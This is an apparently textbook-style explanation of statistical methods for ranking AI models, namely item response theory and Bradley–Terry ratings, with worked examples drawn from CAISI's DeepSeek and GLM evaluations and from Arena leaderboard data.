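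Evaluators can also compare several versions of a statistical model by how well they predict data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, used this method to choose between regressions with and without partial pooling. On a small test, it is just as important to refit with a wider and a narrower prior and check whether the same AI model still leads. If it doesn't, the result depends on the choice of prior.

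Two warning signs are specific to mixed models. If the standard error of a lead is close to the unpaired standard error, as in Mandujano Reyes's first attempt, the model probably lacks a question effect. The clusters may also differ even when the software estimates a variance of exactly zero. Mandujano Reyes got zeros for both variance components in simulated data that he had clustered himself.

All of these checks need data, and small tests provide little. Arawjo notes that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

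## Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how difficult each question is and places questions and models on one scale. An evaluator can then compare models that answered different questions and tell which questions are informative about a particular model. A mixed model also estimates question difficulty, but mainly to remove it from the comparison.

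### The response curve

The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty b has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. The odds of success are e^(θ − b), so a model that is one unit more able than another has 2.7 times its odds on every question.

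That is a strong assumption, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The 2PL model adds a discrimination a for each question:

P = σ( a(θ − b) )

On a question with a discrimination of 2, one unit of ability above the difficulty raises the chance of success from 50% to 88%. With a discrimination of 0.5 it rises only to 62%. (If the discrimination is negative, better models do worse, and the answer key may be wrong.)

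A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The 3PL model therefore adds a floor c, and the 4PL model adds a ceiling d for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, uses the full form:

P = c + (d − c) × σ( a(θ − b) )

A model with an ability of 1 has a 76% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0, discrimination 1, a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. A model with an ability of −3 still has a 28% chance.

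Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of these predictions, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and only differences on the scale are meaningful. All of these versions assume that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known. Clustered questions violate this assumption, which makes the standard errors below too small.

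### Information and the standard error of ability

A question that a model is almost certain to get right reveals little about its ability. IRT measures this with Fisher information, which for the 2PL model is

I(θ) = a² × P(1 − P)

The standard error of a model's ability follows from the sum over all the questions it answered:

standard error of θ = 1 / √( Σ I(θ) )

With a discrimination of 1, the number of questions needed grows quickly as a benchmark becomes too easy:

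| Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 476 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 3,436 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

Raising the discrimination to 2 quadruples the information at the question's own difficulty, but the gain holds only nearby. For a model two units above the difficulty, the sharper question carries less information than the ordinary one (0.07 against 0.10). Guessing also costs information. In the 4PL model the formula becomes

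I(θ) = a² × (P − c)² (d − P)² / ( (d − c)² P(1 − P) )

and a four-option question with no ceiling carries 0.15 at its own difficulty instead of 0.25.

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them under the 1PL model reduces to McNemar's test. If exactly one of them answers a question correctly, the probability that A is the one that does is e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B), because the question's difficulty cancels out. On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, only A was right on 45 and only B on 25, so the estimated gap in ability is ln(45/25) = 0.59, with a standard error of √(1/45 + 1/25) = 0.25. A's lead is 2.4 standard errors, as before.

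A's odds of answering any given question correctly are therefore about 1.8 times B's. The odds ratio calculated from their total scores of 70% and 68% is only 1.1, because most of the questions were very easy or nearly impossible for both models.

### Equal accuracy, different abilities

In the 1PL model, two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right always have the same estimated ability. Their estimates can differ when the questions vary in discrimination. Suppose models C and D answer ten questions, all of difficulty 0, of which five have a discrimination of 2 and five have a discrimination of 0.5. C gets four of the high-discrimination questions and two of the low-discrimination questions right, while D gets two of the high and four of the low, so both score 60%.

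The 2PL model weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, so C scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 9 out of a possible 12.5, and D scores 6. The estimated ability is the θ at which the expected weighted total equals the actual total, which is 0.57 for C and −0.05 for D. With only ten questions, the standard errors are 0.50 and 0.43, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The weighting makes sense if the 2PL model is right, because weak AI models rarely pass a sharp question above their level. But the weights depend on which AI models the evaluator used to estimate them. Also, a buyer whose work resembles the blunt questions would prefer D. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that people misread such results when evaluators don't define ability, which in IRT is a parameter of a statistical model rather than the share of correct answers.

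### Models that took different questions

Suppose model E answers 100 easy questions of difficulty −1 and gets 80 right, and model F answers 100 hard questions of difficulty 1 and gets 60 right. In the 1PL model each ability is the difficulty plus the log-odds of the score:

E: −1 + ln(80/20) = 0.39

F: 1 + ln(60/40) = 1.41

F is the better model by about 3 standard errors, despite scoring 20 points lower. It would be expected to score 92% on the easy questions.

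This only works if some models answered both easy and hard questions. Otherwise, the evaluator could not know that the two sets' difficulties were 2 units apart, and any ranking of E and F would fit the data equally well. Usually a few models that answered every question provide this link.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, found that plain averages produce substantially misleading rankings when many results are missing and questions differ widely in difficulty. Results are also rarely missing at random. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook notes that they are missing by design, and that newer models, which tend to be more capable, are missing different results from older ones.

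### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government has used IRT to estimate how far Chinese AI trails American AI. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It fitted a 1PL model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points mean a threefold change in the odds of solving a task:

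| Model | Score with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI calls these scores Elo, after the chess ratings, but calculates them from the tasks each model solves, not from matches between models. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek makes its odds 3^2.3 = 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap has an interval of about ±40 points, which puts GPT-5.5's odds at 10 to 16 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini has an interval of ±54 points, so it is unresolved which of those two is better.

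The ratio of 12 to 1 is much larger than the benchmark scores seem to suggest:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
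| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | – |

The effect already seen with A and B explains part of the discrepancy. Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks are trivial for both models and a third are impossible for both. On the remaining third, DeepSeek solves 50% and GPT-5.5 solves 93%. Their total scores are then 50% and 64%, an odds ratio of only 1.8. The 12 to 1 ratio applies to a single task of fixed difficulty, provided the 1PL model is right.

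But if the gap really were the same everywhere, it would be surprising to find such different ratios on hacking and on science. Noise explains some of this, especially in the mathematics tests, which have only 30 to 58 problems each. The rest suggests that GPT-5.5's advantage depends on the kind of work. (DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking challenges is not fully independent evidence, because CAISI ran only some of them and used IRT to fill in the rest.)

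### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI also used the scores to estimate a time lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. When CAISI drew trend lines through the scores of the leading American and Chinese models, the American line tended to be roughly eight months ahead.

The ±28 points account for little of the uncertainty in that figure. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about six months after GPT-5 and is about 200 points above it. At that pace the frontier rises about 33 points a month, so 28 points correspond to less than a month of progress.

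The interval takes the benchmarks, their weights, the test conditions and the 1PL model as given. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark among the nine it reported, so those puzzles had a large influence on the result, and they are among DeepSeek's weakest areas. Weights also affect the standard error, which becomes

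standard error of θ = √( Σ w² I(θ) ) / Σ w I(θ)

where w is a question's weight. If an evaluator gives a 30-question test the same total weight as a 489-question one, and every question carries an information of 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.21.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the estimated lag by six months, far more than the published interval would suggest.

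CAISI answers that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, were also non-public, so developers had little chance to train on them. This is a good reply to the charge that CAISI picked tests DeepSeek would fail, but it does not make the suite a fair sample of what people use AI for. A suite with more science tests and fewer hacking tests would have shown a smaller gap.

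The trend is also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda and contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with the roughly constant gap on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Two indexes built from different benchmarks can show different trends even if neither contains an error.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

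CAISI was more careful about some of this in its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. CAISI fitted a separate IRT model for each of these results and added confidence bands to the trend lines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own narrow hacking tasks and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6.

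The drop in the estimated Chinese lag from eight months in May to six in July does not by itself show that the lag shrank, because the tests changed. The new suite had 15 benchmarks, left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a test of breaking into a web browser's code. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower, so test conditions can matter as much as sampling error.

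The assessment defines the scale slightly differently, with 400 points for a tenfold change in odds. By that definition, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek corresponds to odds of 14 to 1. The 12 to 1 figure comes from using a threefold change per 200 points, which is probably rounded.

### Fitting whole benchmarks

CAISI had the result of every task. Most researchers have only published totals, often from different sources. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat each benchmark as if it were a single question with partial credit:

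score = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. To fix the scale, they gave the reasoning test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

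The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap between o3 and GPT-5 equals about three months of progress. Across the models for which both measures exist, the capabilities explained 85% of the variation in an outside measure, the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete.

Using totals discards a good deal of information, including whether a benchmark has 30 questions or 14,000. The fit therefore cannot give the sampling error of a model's estimated capability. Ho and colleagues draw error bars by shifting one model's capability until the fit becomes 5% worse. These bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they are not 95% confidence intervals. Ho and colleagues also think the formula overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models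 have yet done well.

Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and it publishes 90% intervals for the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 2.5-point gap equals about two months of progress. The intervals overlap, but as with accuracies, that doesn't prove the two models are equally capable.

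*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's index score can also change without a retest, because the results of other models added to the evaluation alter the estimated difficulties. Anyone who quotes the index should therefore give the date.

### Few models and many questions

Psychologists usually calibrate an exam by giving a modest number of questions to many people, whereas AI evaluators have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. More questions make the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but estimating a question's difficulty more precisely takes more models. In the 1PL model, if half of N models answer a question correctly, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is about 1/√(0.25N). With CAISI's 35 models, this is 0.34, or 62 points on CAISI's scale. With 1,000 models, it would be 0.06.

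Takayama and Shimizu (2026) observe in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same models repeatedly may reduce the noise in their answers but does not add new respondents. Closely related models are also not fully independent respondents, so 35 models from a handful of companies provide less information than 35 independent models would.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much damage this does. They took question properties and ability distributions from six popular benchmarks, simulated answers under three IRT models, and checked whether four common estimation tools could recover the true values. Over 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster tools could handle large benchmarks, but they gave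 unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

The abilities of AI models often don't follow a normal distribution. A typical collection has a cluster of old or small models and another of recent large ones, with few in between. If every model in the upper cluster passes a question and every model in the lower one fails it, the question's difficulty could lie anywhere in the gap between the clusters, and its discrimination could be almost any large number. If the estimator assumes a normal distribution, its estimates of both will depend on that assumption.

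CAISI's rankings are less exposed to this, because the 1PL model estimates only one number per question and errors in single difficulties partly cancel over many tasks. However, the model assumes that all questions have equal discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) avoided this assumption by also estimating each question's discrimination, but it had the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. CAISI defends its choice by citing the 1PL model's simplicity and strong predictive performance. That is reasonable for a gap of 460 points, but for a gap of 50 an evaluator should check whether the 2PL model gives the same order.

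Mandujano Reyes tried to calculate intervals that reflect the real uncertainty in estimates from a more elaborate method, in which a neural network estimates all the parameters of the 4PL model. He kept the trained network and calculated an approximate posterior distribution for the weights of its last layer. The probability that one model was better than the other exceeded 95% for only two of the 66 pairs among 12 models.

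The wide intervals probably come more from the approximation than from a lack of data, so this result is weak evidence about the models. The models had answered 29,309 questions, enough to give each accuracy a standard error of at most 0.3 points, so an ordinary test could detect a gap of about 1 point. Mandujano Reyes checked that the predictions for held-out answers were well calibrated, but good predictions of single answers do not guarantee that the intervals for ability have the right width. He also found that letting difficulty and discrimination vary together made the calibration much worse, so he kept discrimination fixed.

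### Shortened and adaptive tests

Of the 1,000 questions that A and B answered, only 70 were discordant, meaning that one model was right and the other wrong. If the 1PL model held exactly and an evaluator could find 100 questions that both models had close to an even chance of answering correctly, about 51 of those would be discordant, so the 100 questions would give nearly as much evidence as the full 1,000.

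To shorten a benchmark using item response theory (IRT), an evaluator fits an IRT model to the past answers of many AI models, selects a small set of questions, and uses a new model's answers to them to predict its full score. The best-known early example, tinyBenchmarks (2024), used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions to reproduce the ranking of the full leaderboard.

A short test calibrated on last year's models is likely to be too easy for this year's, because the most informative questions depend on the ability of the model taking the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the more informative half of the mathematics benchmark MGSM at several levels of ability. The overlap it reports implies that the halves for abilities of −1 and 1 shared only about 38% of their questions, compared with the 50% expected for two halves drawn at random.

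Newer work therefore adapts the test to the model being evaluated. After each answer, the evaluator updates the estimate of θ, picks the unused question with the most information at that value, and stops when the standard error is small enough. This requires many calibrated questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reduces the work of preparing them by training one model to predict a question's difficulty from its text and another to write questions of a requested difficulty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 1 to 3% of the questions were enough to predict models' performance on the full set of safety benchmarks.

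Choosing questions by their information does not always help. Mandujano Reyes compared selected subsets of 50 to 1,000 questions with random ones, and neither of his selection rules reliably beat random selection at recovering the ranking from the full set. By the usual calculation, 88% of the questions gave almost no information at the ability of the strongest model, so the rule that used this calculation was choosing from the small number left, which were badly estimated. He attributes the result partly to the ranking he compared against, which came from the same fitted model and was easy for random subsets to recover.

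An adaptive test also gives each model different questions, so the evaluator can no longer count the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and the result depends entirely on the estimated question difficulties. A fixed set of questions for both models is safer for a close comparison.

### More than one kind of ability

Every score so far has assumed that one number can describe a model. A multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a weight for each of them. With two abilities the formula is

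P = σ( a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b )

Suppose AI model G has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in reading images, and H has the reverse. On a pure coding question with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0, G has an 88% chance of answering correctly and H has a 50% chance. On the equivalent image question, the chances are reversed. A one-dimensional item response model fitted to an equal mix of these questions would give G and H the same ability, because their overall accuracy is the same, even though one of them is more likely to be right on each question.

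Real models show milder versions of this. Among the scores that Ho and colleagues' formula predicted badly, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimize for different things. GLM-5.2's smaller lag in hacking than overall is consistent with this pattern, although the two figures come from separate scales.

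*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an alternative called ADeLe, which rates each question in advance on 18 kinds of demand, so a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test. But comparing profiles often doesn't show which model is better overall, and someone who needs a single ranking must still decide how much each dimension counts.

Ho and colleagues' formula, which rates each model with a single number, explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That is enough to rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 with confidence, but the number is much less useful for ranking the leading models. The top ten in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, so a different mix of coding and image questions could change their order.

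## Ratings from pairwise preferences

Many chatbot requests, such as requests for a poem or for advice on a difficult email, have no answer key, but people can still judge which of two answers is better. The best-known leaderboard built on such judgments is Arena, which began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena.

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count, and people may vote as often as they like. After voting, they can continue the same chat with two newly drawn models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and that new and leading models may come up more often. Developers can test unreleased versions in private, a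 practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena has to turn these votes into one score per model, although most pairs of models rarely meet. Suppose A beats B with odds of 1.17 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 1.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply along such a chain, so A should beat C with odds of 1.76 to 1, or 64% of the time. If this rule holds for every chain, each model i must have a strength γᵢ such that the odds of i beating j are γᵢ/γⱼ. The probability is then

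P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

where u is the natural logarithm of γ and σ is the logistic function. This is the 1PL formula from item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952.

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j. If the votes are independent, the logarithm of the probability of all the results together, called the log-likelihood, is

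ℓ(u) = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

The fitted strengths are the ones that maximize this sum. At the maximum, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

The same calculation is a logistic regression. Each vote is a row with one column per model, containing 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all others. The outcome is 1 if the left model won, and the regression coefficients are the strengths. Analysts can therefore use standard software and add columns for other influences on the vote, such as the length of the answers.

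Leaderboards convert strengths into ratings on the scale used in chess, where 400 rating points mean a tenfold change in odds:

rating = 173.7 × u + constant

The constant is arbitrary, like the zero point of the ability scale.

### Why Arena dropped Elo updates

Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system, which changes two players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

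After each vote, Elo changes a model's rating by K times the difference between the actual and expected results. The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the win probability that the current ratings imply, and K controls how far ratings move. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32. If A wins the first vote and B wins the second, B ends up about 3 points ahead. If B wins first and A wins second, A ends up ahead by the same margin, although each model has still won once.

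Giving more weight to recent games makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does not change, so the order of its votes contains no information about its strength. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which adds that the site has the whole history of votes and can fit all the ratings at once. The group had been averaging Elo ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which made the ratings stable but the confidence intervals too wide.

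With the switch, LMSYS also began rating each version of a model separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that voters would prefer the older one 57% of the time. But the June version had replaced the March one on the site, so the two might have faced different voters or prompts. LMSYS brought the March version back to compare them directly.

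### From 540 wins to an interval

If A wins 540 of 1,000 votes against B, the estimated gap is

173.7 × ln(540/460) = 27.9 rating points

with a standard error of

173.7 / √(1,000 × 0.54 × 0.46) = 11.0 rating points

The 95% interval is about 6 to 49 rating points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51% to 57%. For evenly matched models, the standard error with n votes is about 347/√n rating points, so a 95% interval of ±5 points requires about 18,500 votes.

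Those figures assume that voters compare A and B directly. If each is instead compared with other models of known strength in 500 votes, the errors in the two ratings combine and the standard error doubles to 22 rating points. Indirect comparisons therefore need about four times as many votes for the same precision.

With many models, Arena used to calculate intervals by bootstrapping the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a change in July 2025 to a closed formula that gives nearly the same intervals:

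covariance of the strengths = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

Here H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum, and V measures how much the contributions of individual votes vary. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, shows ratings calculated from votes released that month:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 |
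| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1078 | 1071 to 1085 |

Gemini's 31-point rating lead over Grok 4 is much larger than sampling error would explain, but it implies that Gemini would win only 54% of votes between the two. The 1.3-point gap between o3 and ChatGPT-4o has an interval of about ±9 points if the errors are independent. Arena also converts the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model. This range matches Neuhof and Benjamini's guaranteed range for about half the models and is narrower for the rest.

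Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often its matchup appears in the data. The Bradley–Terry model holds only approximately, so the mix of opponents affects the ratings, and the weights keep frequent matchups from dominating them. If the model held exactly, the same strengths would fit any mix of opponents, and the weights would only add noise. The weighting also makes the confidence intervals wider.

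### Which models have to meet

Ratings, like abilities estimated from different questions, are comparable only when the data link the models. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, the votes can't be used to rank one group against the other. Fang and colleagues represent the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each model and a line between any two that have been compared directly. A global ranking requires this graph to be connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every pair of models.

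Ratings can be infinite even when comparisons connect all the models. If a model has won all its votes, the log-likelihood keeps rising as its strength increases and never reaches a maximum. Finite ratings require that, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. TTS Arena, a leaderboard for speech synthesis, handles undefeated newcomers by pulling the ratings slightly towards the average, and this adjustment fades within a few hundred votes. Arena's overall ranking has at least 1,000 votes per model, so it is unlikely to have this problem, but the problem can occur when researchers split the votes into small subsets.

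### Ties

Voters can also call a tie, and often do. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that unrelated models tied 35% of the time.

After the switch to Bradley–Terry, LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. The alternative is to discard ties. If A wins 351 of 1,000 votes, B wins 299 and 350 are ties, the two rules give different gaps:

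| Rule | Gap in rating points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 27.9 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Count ties as half wins | 18.1 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence that A is better is equally strong under both tie rules, but the rating scale differs. Ratings from two sites with different tie rules are therefore not comparable, and anyone who reports a predicted win rate has to say whether it includes ties.

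Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own. With d for the difference in strength, the probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

where ν sets how common ties are. In the example, d is 0.16 and ν is 1.08. For a single pair, this gives the same 28-point gap as discarding the ties, but it also predicts how often two models will tie. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, modelling ties better accounted for most of the improvement they achieved over plain Bradley–Terry in predicting new votes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, go further and question whether a draw means that two models are equally good at all.

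### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = u_A − u_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z measures the difference between the two answers in one style feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each c is a coefficient estimated from all the votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

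If the coefficient for length were 0.5, a model that always wrote 600 tokens against an opponent's 300 would gain 0.17 in log-odds, or 29 rating points, enough to account for all of A's lead in the example of 540 wins. Length was the dominant style factor in the real data. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

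The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can remove too much. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and may also be better, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. The unadjusted rating is the better measure of which answers people prefer as they stand.

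Other sites and later versions adjust for more factors. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes loading time. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. It found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, and added a variable to the regression for each.

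### Whether votes are independent

The standard error of 11 rating points assumes 1,000 independent votes, but some people vote many times. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that 115 of the 13,383 people in an early Arena dataset had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 people submitted about 6,800 different prompts. If one of them always prefers short answers, that person's votes are related in the same way as questions about one passage.

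An analyst who knows who cast each vote can treat voters as clusters, but Arena's larger public dataset from 2025 does not identify voters. Bakshi and colleagues instead compared the variance of the results with the variance that independent votes would produce. It was 1.71 times as large in the 2023–24 votes and 1.13 times as large in the 2025 votes. Some of this excess may come from errors in the Bradley–Terry model, so it is only a rough guide to dependence between votes. But if the variance of A's 28-point lead were 1.71 times as large, the interval would run from about 0 to 56 rating points, and the lead would no longer be significant.

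Arena filters the votes to reduce such problems. It limits how many votes it keeps on the most frequent prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes when Arena strengthened the filter in July 2025. Since September 2025 it has also discarded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Neither filter makes one person's remaining votes independent of each other.

### One strength for every prompt

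A single rating averages over whatever prompts people submit. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes on coding prompts and 38% on writing prompts. With equal numbers of both, A wins 54% overall and leads by 28 rating points. If the share of coding prompts falls to 40%, A wins 50.8% and leads by 6, although neither model has changed.

Such a shift occurred in May 2026, when Arena began to count votes that came with longer and harder prompts and more coding. The interval around a rating reflects the uncertainty from sampling votes under the current mix of prompts, not how the rating would change under a different mix.

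Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that preferences differ so much between groups that a global ranking is largely misleading. They analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. By their count, 72% of decisive votes were cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The spread of ratings was about a hundred times as large in rankings for individual languages as in the global ranking. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages.

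These figures are weaker evidence than they look. By the same count, A's 540 wins and 460 losses would contain 920 cancelled votes, or 92%, even if all voters had the same tastes and voted with some randomness. The large spreads are also suspect, because the groups could have as few as 50 votes for dozens of models, and a model that wins its only two votes gets an unbounded rating. Moondra and colleagues found smaller spreads in random groups of votes, which would be good evidence of a language effect if those groups were equally small. They also give the top model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, which is rated 50 points lower, but the correct figure is 57%.

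Gârbacea and colleagues found that the 115 frequent voters' individual Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the global ranking. But with about 59 prompts per person and 20 models, each model had about six votes per person, which gives a standard error of roughly 140 rating points. Rankings that noisy would correlate poorly with the global one even if everyone agreed. Elo ratings calculated from the same votes had a correlation of 0.43, so much of the apparent disagreement depends on the method.

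*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a more careful approach, replacing each strength u with a function of the prompt and calculating intervals for the result. Rankings varied substantially between kinds of prompt, but many of the apparent differences in rank could have been due to noise. Ratings for specific kinds of prompt are less precise because each uses fewer votes. Splitting the votes equally between eight categories makes each standard error 2.8 times as large.

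In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) keep a single list but aim to choose the top group of models so that no large set of users prefers some excluded model to every model in the group. They show on Arena data that a Bradley–Terry ranking can fail to meet this condition.

### Transitivity and near-copies

If voters usually preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of strengths could reproduce their choices. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports such a cycle in early Arena data among three weak models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. One cycle proves little. Three equally good models will form one by chance a quarter of the time, and 20 models make 1,140 groups of three. The same data also contained a model that beat every other one head to head. (AI judges can have cyclic preferences too, as *Investigating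 Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) discusses.)

Bakshi and colleagues ran a better test on the 1.8 million votes. They fitted models that allow cycles and checked their predictions on votes left out of the fit. These models improved on Bradley–Terry's predictions by at most about 0.02%, and they predicted worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the fitting data. Cycles therefore seem to matter little on Arena.

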